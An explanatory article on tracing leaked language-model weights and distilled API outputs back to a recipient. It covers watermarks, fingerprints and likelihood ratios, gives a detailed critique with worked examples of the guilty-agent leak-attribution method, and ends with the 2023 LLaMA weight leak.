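# Tracing leaked model weights and distilled outputs to one API customer with the guilty-agent method

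## The tracing problem and the terms it needs

Leak tracing is the attempt to work out, from leaked material, which of its recipients leaked it. In 2009, Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina published a method that computes the probability that each recipient of shared records leaked some of them. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now face a similar problem, because some of what they give customers can be used to build a competing product.

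Suppose such a company finds a model on a public website that phrases its answers the same way as the company's own model and makes the same odd mistakes. The company has thousands of customers and wants to know which of them is responsible. It first has to establish why the two models are similar, because the similarity could have several causes, and not all of them involve a customer.

### What a customer receives

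A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole passage as a product of these steps:

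p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor on the right depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights file for today's leading models probably runs to several terabytes. Anyone with that file and the computers to run it has the model's capabilities without the cost of creating them and can modify the model at will.

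Customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which their software sends a prompt and receives text. The weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider records the traffic under an account, which is a set of credentials linked to a name and usually a means of payment. In terms of the formula, the customer collects samples of x.

The provider is the owner, the party that hands something out, and each customer is a recipient. A business partner that gets a copy of the weights is also a recipient, but API customers receive the model's outputs instead. Whom the owner can reasonably suspect depends on this difference.

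### Weights, text or a student model

The model on the website may use the owner's own weights, perhaps slightly retrained. If so, the list of API accounts is the wrong place to look, because ordinary API use never gives customers the weights. According to Xu and colleagues, weights are likely to leak through mishandling by people with access to the file or theft by cyberattack. The list of suspects is therefore short, and the owner knows most of them by name.

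The owner may instead find a dataset of prompts and model answers that someone has posted or sold. Here a customer did receive the objects that were found, and an owner that kept its logs can compare them with the dataset line by line. This is the AI case most similar to the shared records of 2009.

The website's model may also be a student, which is a model trained on the outputs of another model, the teacher. This kind of training is called distillation, and it is often ordinary. Toner points out that the major companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and that outside researchers do it too, mostly without objection. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher's terms of use. An authorised developer may train the student on the teacher's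 internal activations, while an adversarial one often has only the text that came through the API. How good the student becomes depends partly on how much of that text the developer can get and how much computing power it has for training.

Unlike a stolen file, a student has its own weights and need not contain any of the teacher's text word for word. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot be used to steal a model wholesale. It is part of a larger training process, most commonly as a source of training data, and lets a developer shorten or skip some of the work. An owner who finds a student therefore has to infer from its behaviour which text shaped it, and then from that text which account received it. The other inputs to the training run make both steps less certain.

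There may also have been no leak. Developers train on overlapping collections of public text, which now include a lot of AI output that people posted for innocent reasons. This alone can make two models resemble each other, so the resemblance that started the inquiry is little more than a reason to test the suspect model.

### Access and marks

The tests an owner can run depend on its access to the suspect model. Researchers call a test white-box when the tester has the model's weights, and black-box when the tester can only send prompts and read the answers. The owner can run white-box tests if a thief publishes the weights, but only black-box tests if a competitor sells the model through its own API.

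*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) credits white-box methods with robust verification but notes that testers rarely have the weights in real deployments. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) report that further training on clean data can weaken the trace of the teacher in a student's answers, even though the trace remains easy to identify in the student's weights.

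With either kind of access, the owner has stronger evidence if it hid something in advance. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern, in text or in weights, that the owner can test for, usually with a secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains a common design for text. At many points in a sentence, several words would work equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "the weather today was cold and". Normally a random number determines which word is used. A watermarking system derives that number from the secret key and the few words just before. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage fit the key better than expected by chance.

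A single choice provides very little evidence, so the test needs a long text in which the model often had several reasonable ways to continue. "2 + 2 =" has only one right continuation, so the watermark can't influence the choice. Computer code generally carries less of the watermark than other text because it also leaves the model fewer options.

Some watermarks carry over from text to the models trained on it. *TextSeal* (2026) defines a watermark as radioactive if a model trained on the marked text inherits a detectable bias in its choice of tokens. If a watermark in API text left no detectable trace in a student model trained on that text, it could not help trace the student.

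Researchers use "fingerprint" in two senses. Xu and colleagues apply "model fingerprinting" to any method of verifying a model's identity or provenance, including methods that embed nothing and rely on the model's natural peculiarities. Such a fingerprint can be identical in every copy. The narrower sense, which is the useful one for tracing, is a mark that differs from one recipient's copy to the next. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses the word broadly, for secret prompts that draw a prearranged response from the model, but also describes the narrower use. An owner that shares its weights with several hosting companies can train different secret prompt-response pairs into each company's copy, then later query a suspect service to see which pairs it reproduces.

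### Which model, which account, which operator

The question "Which customer is responsible?" combines three others: which model the copy came from, which account the material left through, and who controlled that account. The person or organisation in control is the operator, who may not be the registered holder and may run many accounts at once.

Investigators of computer intrusions have had to make similar distinctions for years. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, the traffic that hits a Defense Department system in San Francisco comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. The intruder who has taken over her computer is in Greece and belongs to a crime group whose leader is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. Identifying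 the machine may be enough to stop the attack, but punishing the attacker requires much more information.

An API account is much like the computer in Arkansas. A provider can close it without knowing who operates it, but needs to know that to sue. Closing one account may also achieve little if the operator has others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

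Most published methods identify only which model a copy came from. Chang and colleagues' test, for example, checks whether a suspect model's answers align more closely with the owner's secret watermark key than with decoy keys the owner never used. A positive result is evidence that the suspect trained on text the teacher produced under that key. But if every customer receives text under the same key, the test can't identify which account supplied the training data. Anthropic states that its own watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

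Most of this research aims to prove ownership or to identify AI-written text, and neither requires knowing which customer was involved. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) treats these aims as separate problems, since identifying a passage as a model's output differs from showing that a rival service derives from that model.

To trace leaked material to an account, the owner needs some difference between what that account received and what all the others received. The difference can be deliberate, such as a fingerprint, or accidental. For example, a customer who sent ten thousand unusual prompts holds ten thousand answers that probably nobody else has. To identify the operator, the owner needs evidence from outside the leaked material, such as payment records, network addresses and anything else that connects the account to people. Lin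 lists sources for attribution ranging from technical forensics to human intelligence and geopolitics, and some uncertainty remains even with all of them.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose the owner does have a mark that differs between accounts, and the test for one account's mark comes out positive. How confident should the owner be that this account was the source? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its odds form makes the arithmetic easy. Let H be the hypothesis that the account was the source and E the positive test. The usual version of the rule, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, multiplies the probability of H by the probability of E given H, and divides by the probability of E. Write the same thing for "not H", divide one equation by the other, and the probability of E cancels:

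P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 accounts, and exactly one of them supplied the text used to train a student model. The owner has no evidence yet to distinguish the accounts, so the prior odds that account 417 was the source are 1 to 999. The test for an account's mark comes out positive 99 times in 100 if that account was the source, and once in 100 if it was not. The second figure is the false-match rate, the probability of a positive result for a recipient that leaked nothing. The owner tests account 417 and gets a positive result.

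The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. The posterior odds are therefore 99 to 999, roughly 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. The account is probably innocent even though the test flagged it. If the owner ran the same test on all 1,000 accounts, it would very likely flag the real source, along with about ten innocent accounts. It is easy to mistake the 1 per cent false-match rate for the chance that a flagged account is innocent.

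Rare causes need strong evidence because the likelihood ratio has to overcome low prior odds. With 1,000 accounts, it takes a ratio of 999 to reach even odds. If the owner could cut the false-match rate to 1 in 100,000 and still catch the true source 99 times in 100, the ratio would be 99,000 and the posterior odds about 99 to 1. Two positive tests with a ratio of 99 each would give a combined ratio of 9,801 and odds of almost 10 to 1, but only if the tests err independently, so scoring the same passage twice adds no evidence.

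The example also assumed that one of the accounts must be the source, which the owner may not know when tracing a student model. If there is only an even chance that any account was involved, the prior odds for account 417 drop to 1 to 1,999, and the original positive test gives a probability of just under 5 per cent that the account is the source.

Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio to report evidence in court, and they insist on naming the alternative explanation. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, object to the statement that glass on a suspect's clothes is "consistent with" a broken window, because it omits how probable the glass would be if the suspect had nothing to do with the window. The choice of alternative can greatly change the ratio. In the primer's burglary case, the DNA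 profile of a bloodstain at the scene is more than a billion times more probable if the suspect left the stain than if an unknown, unrelated person did. For DNA on the handle of the hammer, the question is whether the suspect handled the hammer or his DNA reached it indirectly, and the ratio is about 400.

A positive test for the mark may be overwhelming evidence that the text once went to account 417 rather than to any other account, but whether the account's holder passed it on is a separate question. A thief with the holder's password could have collected the same text, or a stranger could have copied it from a forum where the holder had posted it in good faith. The mark would match just as well in either case, so the likelihood ratio between a deliberate leak and either of these explanations may be close to 1.

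## The guilty-agent method for shared records

Any case against a recipient must account for the possibility that no recipient was involved. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina (2011) assign a probability to that possibility and build their method around it. They call recipients "agents", hence the name "guilty-agent method". Their article is the journal version of work they first published in 2009, in a Stanford technical report and at the International Conference on Data Engineering.

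The guilty-agent method was designed for ordinary business data, such as patient records that a hospital gives to researchers or payroll that a company sends to a contractor. The contractor needs the exact salaries and bank account numbers, so the owner can't hide a watermark by changing a few digits. The method therefore leaves the real records unchanged and relies on differences in which records each recipient gets. Sometimes the owner also adds planted objects, which are fake but realistic records that go to one recipient or a few.

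### Requests and planted objects

The owner holds a set T of objects, such as customer records. Each recipient Uᵢ asks for some of them and gets a set Rᵢ. In an explicit request, the recipient names a condition and gets every object that meets it. For example, a firm that handles billing for Californian customers needs every Californian record. In a sample request, the recipient asks only for a certain number of objects. A marketing agency that wants to survey 1,000 customers can work with any 1,000, so the owner can choose which ones to send.

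Planted objects have a precedent in the mailing-list trade. A company that sells a list of addresses for a single mailing may include a few trace addresses that it controls. If the buyer uses the list again, the seller receives the second mailing too. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina adapted this idea to many recipients, each of whom can get different planted objects.

A planted object only works if the recipient can't tell that it is fake. A made-up email address, for instance, needs a working inbox, because the recipient might write to it. A message from anyone else suggests that the address has leaked. But somebody has to set up and watch every inbox, which limits how many the owner can use. In medicine, planting records of invented patients also harms nobody, whereas changing a real patient's record could affect that patient's treatment.

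### The guilt score

Suppose the owner finds a leaked set S on a website or in a third party's files. A recipient counts as guilty if it leaked at least one object in S. Each recipient can reply that the third party got the data elsewhere. A customer whose record is in S may also buy from another company, which may have sold the record, or someone may have pieced the record together from public sources.

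The guess probability p is the probability that the third party obtained an object by any such route, without a recipient's help. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggest estimating it by asking a person with skills and resources similar to the third party's to find the email addresses of 100 people. If that person finds 90, p is about 0.9. The same person might find only 20 of the 100 people's bank account numbers, which would make p about 0.2 for account numbers. Each object could have its own p, but using one value for all of them simplifies the formulas.

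The score rests on two assumptions. The independence assumption is that the source of each object in S is independent of the sources of the others. The single-source assumption is that each object in S came from exactly one recipient or from none.

For an object t in S, let Vₜ be the set of recipients who held t, and |Vₜ| the number of recipients in that set. The probability that no recipient supplied t is p, so the probability that one of the recipients in Vₜ did is 1 − p. The owner has no reason to suspect one holder more than another, so each is equally likely to have supplied t, with probability (1 − p)/|Vₜ|. The probability that a particular holder did not supply t is therefore 1 − (1 − p)/|Vₜ|.

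Because of the independence assumption, the owner can multiply these probabilities over all the leaked objects that Uᵢ held. The product is the probability that Uᵢ supplied none of them, and 1 minus the product is the guilt score:

Guilt score of Uᵢ = 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p)/|Vₜ|), with the product taken over every t in both S and Rᵢ

In a small example, recipient U₁ received objects t₁ and t₂, recipient U₂ received t₁ and t₃, all three objects leaked, and p is 0.5. Both recipients held t₁, so each has a 0.25 chance of having supplied it. Only U₁ held t₂, so the chance that U₁ supplied it is 0.5. The probability that U₁ supplied neither is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so its guilt score is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The same calculation gives U₂ the same score. The two scores add up to more than 1 because both recipients may be guilty.

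The formula also shows why planted objects are useful. If only one recipient got a particular fictitious customer, |Vₜ| is 1. Hardly anyone could invent the same customer independently, so p for that object is close to 0. The object's factor is then also close to 0, which makes the recipient's score close to 1 whatever else is in S.

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina defend the single-source assumption as conservative. In reality, a third party might guess an object that a recipient also leaked. The formula counts such an object as guessed, which lowers the recipient's score. This defence is fair, but it doesn't extend to the independence assumption, which can raise a score considerably.

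A long list of easily found objects can produce a high score without any leak. If only one recipient held ten of the email addresses that turned up, and p is 0.9 for each, its score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. With fifty such addresses it is 0.995. The product also includes only objects that turned up, so the score is the same whether the recipient held just those fifty addresses or 50,000, although the absence of the other 49,950 would surely matter to an investigator.

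### Sixteen objects and two recipients

The paper's analysis includes a case where the score is badly wrong. The owner gave all 16 of its objects to U₁ and 8 of them to U₂. All 16 turn up, and p is again 0.5.

Both recipients held all eight of U₂'s objects, so each object contributes a factor of 0.75, and U₂'s score is 1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90. U₁ has the same eight factors, plus eight factors of 0.5 for the objects that only it held, and scores 0.9996. A higher p lowers both scores, and U₂'s falls faster. At p = 0.9, U₂ scores 0.34 and U₁ scores 0.71.

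The score of 0.90 is weaker evidence against U₂ than it looks, because U₁ alone could have supplied everything in S. U₂ never held eight of the objects in S, so those must have come from U₁ or from a guess. If they came from U₁, it would be natural to suppose that U₁ passed on its whole file, which would account for all of S without a leak from U₂.

The paper's appendix allows for this with a model in which a recipient that leaks at all leaks everything it has. Under that model, U₂'s probability of guilt drops from 0.90 to about 0.002. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If U₁ leaked, it supplied all 16 objects, and the single-source assumption leaves none for U₂. So U₂ can be guilty only if the third party guessed the eight objects that U₂ never held, which has probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. The other eight then came either from U₂ as a batch or also from outside, and even odds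 between the two give 0.002.

Ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior probability for each recipient, gives a third answer. Suppose that each recipient has a 0.01 chance of leaking, independently of the other, and that a leaker leaks its whole set. Let p now be the chance, before anyone has seen S, that the third party can get a given object without help. There are four possibilities:

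| Who leaked | Prior probability | Probability that all 16 turn up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ only | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099000 |
| Both | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001000 |
| U₂ only | 0.0099 | 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.0039 | 0.0000387 |
| Neither | 0.9801 | 0.5¹⁶ ≈ 0.000015 | 0.0000150 |

The products add up to 0.0100537. The two rows in which U₂ leaked account for 0.0001387 of that, so the probability that U₂ is guilty is about 0.014. For U₁ it is 0.995.

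Finding S hardly changes the case against U₂, whose probability of guilt was already 0.01. The leaked set is only about 1.4 times as probable if U₂ leaked as if it didn't. The exact probability of guilt depends on the prior, but the pattern is the same for other priors. With a prior of 0.1 for each recipient, U₂ ends up at about 0.103.

This calculation gives a higher figure than the appendix because it includes the possibility that both recipients leaked the same objects, which the single-source assumption excludes. Most of the 0.014 comes from the 1 in 100 chance that U₂ also leaked, which a leak by U₁ does not rule out.

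### Why the answers differ

Part of the gap between 0.90 and 0.014 comes from the meaning of p. The experiment with 100 email addresses measures how often someone finds an address without a recipient's help. The formula instead requires p to be the probability that no recipient supplied the object, given that it has turned up in S. This posterior probability depends on how likely a leak was in the first place.

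The difference can be large. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that some recipient leaked a given object, and an even chance that the third party could find it anyway. Out of 10,000 such objects, recipients would leak 100, and the third party would find 4,950 of the rest by itself. So 98 per cent of the 5,050 objects it holds came without any recipient's help, but the formula would put that share at 50 per cent. At p = 0.5 the two readings agree only if the prior chance that a recipient leaked the object is one in three, which is very high for trusted business partners.

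The result also depends on the assumption that each object's origin is independent of the others. The eight objects that only U₁ held are good evidence that U₁ leaked its file, which would also account for the eight shared objects. Under the independence assumption, the owner can't draw this inference. The method instead gives each shared object a separate 0.25 chance of having come from U₂, so the chance that at least one of the eight did is 0.90.

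Correcting the meaning of p while keeping independence doesn't fix the method. If each recipient again has a 0.01 prior chance of leaking anything, but now decides about each object separately, Bayes' rule gives both U₁ and U₂ a probability of guilt of about 0.02. That is reasonable for U₂ but too low for U₁, because all 16 objects have turned up where guessing would have produced about eight. It is suspicious that the 16 objects turned up together, but a model that treats their origins as independent can't take that into account. The original formula gives U₁ a high score only because p = 0.5, read as a posterior, already assumes that a recipient supplied each object with probability one half.

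The guilt score is Bayesian in a limited sense. It is a probability conditional on S, and the arithmetic is correct if p is a posterior probability, the holders of each object are equally suspect, and the objects arrived independently. But the formula has no prior probability that a particular recipient leaks, and no term for the probability of the whole leaked set if that recipient were innocent.

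An owner who wanted both would have to estimate how often its partners leak and whether they leak single records or whole files, and it may have little basis for either estimate. The score requires neither estimate, and it ranks suspects reasonably well here, placing U₁ above U₂. But an owner that acts against every recipient with a score of about 0.9 would still accuse both U₁ and U₂.

Someone who copies a database takes many records at once. The independence assumption would be more realistic if the records had leaked one at a time, for example because different employees looked up individual customers for different buyers.

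### Deciding who gets which objects

The second half of the paper covers what the owner can do before any leak. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina measure how well an allocation would separate a guilty recipient from an innocent one. Suppose Uᵢ leaks its entire set, so S = Rᵢ. Then Δ(i, j) is the guilt score of Uᵢ minus the guilt score of Uⱼ. It is never negative, because no other recipient can hold more of S than Uᵢ. It is zero if Uⱼ holds everything Uᵢ holds.

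In the 16-object case, U₁'s set contains all of U₂'s. If U₂ leaked its eight objects and the owner found nothing else, both recipients would score 0.90 and the owner could not tell which one was guilty.

The owner wants every Δ to be large, but with n recipients there are n(n − 1) of them, and they all depend on p. The paper therefore uses a simpler quantity, the relative overlap |Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ|/|Rᵢ|, which is the share of Uᵢ's objects that Uⱼ also holds. The smaller this share is, the less guilty an innocent Uⱼ will look when Uᵢ's set leaks. The owner can try to minimise either the sum of these overlaps over all pairs of recipients or the largest overlap.

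With explicit requests, the recipients' conditions determine the real objects, so the owner can only decide where to put planted ones. The algorithm e-optimal places them one at a time. At each step it gives the next planted object to the recipient for which it reduces the sum of relative overlaps the most. That reduction is

(1/|Rᵢ| − 1/(|Rᵢ| + 1)) × Σⱼ |Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ|

The planted object adds one item to Uᵢ's set, Rᵢ, but no other agent receives it, so every overlap with another agent's set becomes a smaller fraction of Rᵢ.

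Suppose U₁ holds t₁ and t₂, U₂ holds only t₁, and the owner can plant only one object. U₂ holds half of U₁'s set and U₁ holds all of U₂'s, so the overlaps add up to 1.5. If the planted object goes to U₁, the sum falls to 1/3 + 1, or about 1.33. If it goes to U₂, the sum falls to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The algorithm picks U₂ because that sum is lower. Without the planted object, a leak by U₂ would be impossible to tell from a partial leak by U₁.

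With sample requests, the owner can reduce overlap by choosing which real objects each recipient gets. The s-overlap algorithm always hands out an object that the fewest recipients hold so far. If the requests add up to no more than the number of objects, no two recipients share any, and each leaked object implicates only one recipient. Above that total, some sharing is unavoidable.

How the owner spreads that sharing affects how well a leak can distinguish recipients. Suppose four recipients each want two of four objects. The owner could give t₁ and t₂ to both U₁ and U₂, and t₃ and t₄ to both U₃ and U₄. Every object has two holders, which is the best possible average. But U₁ and U₂ now have identical sets, so no leak of real objects could distinguish them. Alternatively, the owner could arrange the sets in a ring: t₁ and t₂; t₂ and t₃; t₃ and t₄; t₄ and t₁. Every object still has two holders,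 but no two recipients share more than one object.

At p = 0.5, the average Δ is slightly higher for the identical pairs (0.29) than for the ring (0.27), but the smallest Δ is 0 for the pairs and 0.19 for the ring. An owner who looked only at the average would choose the pairs, which make it impossible to identify a single leaker.

The s-overlap algorithm can produce either arrangement because it only counts how many recipients hold each object. S-max avoids the identical pairs by choosing the object that least increases the largest relative overlap between any two recipients. A third algorithm, s-sum, chooses the object that adds least to the sum of relative overlaps. Its choice can differ from that of s-overlap when recipients ask for different numbers of objects, because one shared object is a larger part of a small set.

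### Simulations

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina tested e-optimal on a difficult case with 10 objects and 10 recipients, each requesting 8 of the objects. Without planted objects, the average Δ was only about 0.07. When e-optimal placed planted objects that made up about 10 per cent of what the recipients got, even the smallest Δ was above 0.3.

The jump follows from the formula. As a rough check, if p is 0 and each real object has exactly eight holders, a recipient whose eight objects leak scores 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 0.66. Any other recipient shares at least six of the eight and scores 0.55 with six or 0.61 with seven, so the leaker barely stands out. Adding one planted object to each set raises the leaker's score to 1, while a recipient that shares all eight real objects stays at 0.66, so the gap is at least 0.34.

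For sample requests, the simulations used 50 objects and up to 31 recipients. The difficulty depends mainly on the load, which is the total number of objects requested divided by the number available, or equivalently the average number of holders per object. At a load of 4.5, the average Δ was about 0.5. A rough calculation with p = 0 again gives a similar result. A recipient that leaks ten objects with 4.5 holders each on average scores about 0.92, while another that holds two of those ten scores about 0.40.

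These results are encouraging for planted objects and careful allocation, but Δ only compares one guilt score with another. The simulations show that the gap between scores widens, not that recipients with a score of 0.9 are guilty nine times in ten. Δ also describes a recipient that leaks its whole set at once, which the independence assumption in the other half of the paper excludes.

### Later tests and objections

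Yilmaz and Ayday (2020), in *Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data*, measured how often a version of the formula identifies the right recipient. In their setting, a person shares genetic data with many service providers and changes about a tenth of the data points, differently in each copy. They note that the original formula uses independence assumptions to keep the computation efficient. Their version drops the guess probability because they assume that a provider leaked the data. For each leaked data point, they divide the blame equally among the providers whose copies had the same value there, and they accuse the provider with the highest score.

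They compared this with a much simpler rule that calculates what share of the changes made to each provider's copy reappear in the leaked data, then accuses the provider with the highest share. The test used real genetic data from 99 people, with 1,000 data points for each, and 1,000 providers, one of which leaked its copy after randomly altering or deleting some of the points. The simple rule was slightly more accurate. With 10,000 providers, it still identified the leaker 99 per cent of the time when the leaker had altered 44 per cent of the data.

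So weighting by number of holders, which is the core of the guilt score, did not improve the results in this test. The test was also easy for both rules, since each copy carried about 100 changes and there was always exactly one leaker. The scores would have meant little as probabilities. By a rough estimate, an innocent provider in this set-up scores around 0.6 because its copy agrees with the leaked one at so many unaltered points.

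Yilmaz and Ayday expected more difficulty with collusion, in which several recipients combine their copies. As the number of colluders grows, the simple rule gives guilty and innocent providers similar scores. They did not test the adapted guilt formula against colluders, so their experiments don't show whether its weighting would help.

Recipients can also defeat planted objects by colluding. Two recipients who compare their files will notice a customer who appears in only one of them, and can delete that customer before they leak the rest. The owner can therefore give some marks to several recipients, so that colluders can't find all of them by comparing files. Yilmaz and Ayday use a code by Boneh and Shaw for this. In a version for four recipients, the owner divides the marks into three blocks. The first recipient gets all three blocks, the second gets the last two, the third gets the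 last, and the fourth gets none.

If the first and third recipients collude, they can see and scramble the first two blocks, where their copies differ, but they can't see the last block, which is the same in both copies. The owner finds the second block scrambled and the last intact, and so accuses the third recipient, the only one whose copy changes between those two blocks. If the scrambling happens to leave all the second block's marks in place, the owner would instead accuse the second recipient, who is innocent. Longer blocks make this less likely but require more changes to the data.

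In *AuditShare*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2019) credit Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina with the first allocation method and list several objections to such methods. Colluding recipients can leak only the objects they have in common, or remove the special ones. The owner may have leaked the data itself, through a dishonest employee or a poorly protected server. The owner could even frame a recipient, because it knows exactly which objects that recipient holds. And if nobody kept reliable records, a recipient can deny having received the objects. None of these objections concerns the formula itself, but they all affect how far a high score can be trusted, because the score is calculated on the assumption that the owner is honest and its records are correct.

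Zhang and colleagues propose a system in which the owner doesn't know who holds which planted object. For each real object, the owner prepares two packages that both contain it but have different planted objects. The recipient takes one package through oblivious transfer, a cryptographic protocol that hides the recipient's choice from the owner and the contents of the other package from the recipient. Every recipient gets all the real objects and a random selection of the planted ones. A notary certifies the exchange so that neither side can lie about it later.

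If data leaks, an arbitrator such as a court starts from the hypothesis that a given party is innocent and calculates how probable the leaked set would be in that case. The guilt score doesn't include this probability. In the 16-object example, a leak of all 16 objects is unsurprising if U₂ is innocent and U₁ leaked its file, so it gives no reason to accuse U₂. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't identify a recipient as a leaker, even if it took part, when the other colluders could have produced the leaked set without it.

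This design requires the owner to plant at least two fake objects for every real one, and it at least doubles the size of each recipient's dataset. With six recipients and 20,000 planted objects, a leak of 5 per cent of a recipient's data was enough to identify that recipient with 99.99 per cent accuracy. With nine recipients, the same accuracy required about 200,000 planted objects.

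## Weights leaked by outside recipients: LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024

The guilty-agent method can tell two recipients apart only if they received different data, and a company that shares model weights may well send everyone the same file. Weights from Meta leaked in 2023 and weights from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, both apparently through outside recipients. In Meta's case, the best clue to the source was a web link. Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee but did not explain how he knew.

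### The LLaMA torrent

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, or weights. Google and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through an API or a consumer product, but Meta offered researchers the weights themselves. People in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

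According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, an approved applicant got an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that lets anyone who has it download the files. The applicant pasted the link into a short script from Meta. The script fetched the weights and compared each file's checksum, a number computed from the file's contents, with a list fetched through the same link.

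About a week after Meta began taking requests for LLaMA, the model's weights were on the forum 4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* traces the leak to a user called "llamanon", who posted a torrent (a way to share large files directly between users' computers). Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's repository to "save bandwidth".

The possible sources were the approved applicants who had downloaded the files by then, Meta's staff, and anyone who had broken into either group's computers. The number of these applicants is unclear. In a letter on the US Senate (2023) website, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta that June how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had used, and what it had done to track the model since. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment to VentureBeat about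 the letter.

The recipients' copies were probably identical. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. This is good evidence if his official copy came from a separate approval, a detail missing from the article. Meta's script is also consistent with all recipients getting the same files, since the applicant had to change only the link.

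While downloading the torrent, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link in one of them. Presser (2023), in *llama-dl*, describes it as the leaker's "own unique download link", left in by accident. He used it to download all four models from Meta's server, and his torrent program accepted the files as identical to those in the torrent.

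The match between the files is weak evidence of who leaked them, because if every applicant's link led to the same weights, any of those links would have passed Presser's test. The presence of this particular link in the torrent is the incriminating evidence.

Presser posted the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours. In the transcript of his interview with The Verge, which he published under the username shawwn, he doubted that the leaker worked for Meta. He thought Meta could identify the person by searching its list of links for the one in the torrent, but he was guessing at how the approval system worked. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the leaker had left in a "unique identifier code" meant for catching leakers. It gave no source for this, and the code was probably the same link. Signed links are meant to control who can download a file, so the link's value for tracing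 may have been unintended.

Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. It said publicly only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", so it is unknown whether Meta ever looked up the link.

Meta did try to limit the spread. In *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, it asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove Presser's repository, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories. Meta also asked for action against "the account holder", Presser, who had signed his work with his own name, but it did not mention the person who posted the torrent. By then the request could do little about the leak itself, because Presser had put a full copy on another server about 90 minutes after Meta disabled the link, and the torrent needed no central server.

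### Ten recipients with the same files

The guilt score shows what an owner could have learned from the LLaMA weights alone. Nobody can guess billions of parameters or reproduce them by training a model independently, so the guess probability p covers only leaks that bypass the recipients, for example through a dishonest employee of the owner or a break-in at its servers.

Suppose ten recipients hold identical files and p is 0.1. If the owner treats the whole release as one object, each recipient's chance of having supplied it is 0.9/10, or 0.09. But the owner could also count each of the four models as an object, or each weight file. Meta's script splits the larger models into pieces and downloads 15 weight files in all. With k objects, every recipient's score is 1 − (1 − 0.09)ᵏ:

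| What counts as an object | Number of objects | Each recipient's guilt score | Δ between any two recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole release | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Each model | 4 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Each weight file | 15 | 0.76 | 0 |

Finding more of the release raises all ten scores by the same amount, so it never distinguishes the recipients. This holds for any number of recipients n, because the score, 1 − (1 − (1 − p)/n)ᵏ, is the same for every recipient.

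The size of the score is also close to meaningless here. The last row implies between seven and eight guilty recipients on average, although a single leaker could have supplied every file. The score rose from 0.09 to 0.76 only because Meta had split its models into pieces for easier handling. The method assumes that each piece leaked independently, so it allows the third piece of the largest model to have come from one researcher and the fourth from another, which is absurd. If exactly one source supplied everything, the correct score is 0.09, and the owner learns nothing about the ten recipients by counting the files.

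Adding the link to the leaked set changes the result. If Meta sent that link to only one applicant and nobody could have guessed its code, the link works like a planted object and raises that applicant's guilt score to 1. The other nine stay at 0.76 if the owner counts weight files, even though the link is a good reason to clear them. If Meta had sent the same link to three applicants, each would have a one-in-three chance of having supplied it.

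Even a unique link identifies only the person Meta sent it to. That person may have forwarded the email to a colleague, or an intruder may have read it. The leaker could also have removed the link by deleting one small file before making the torrent.

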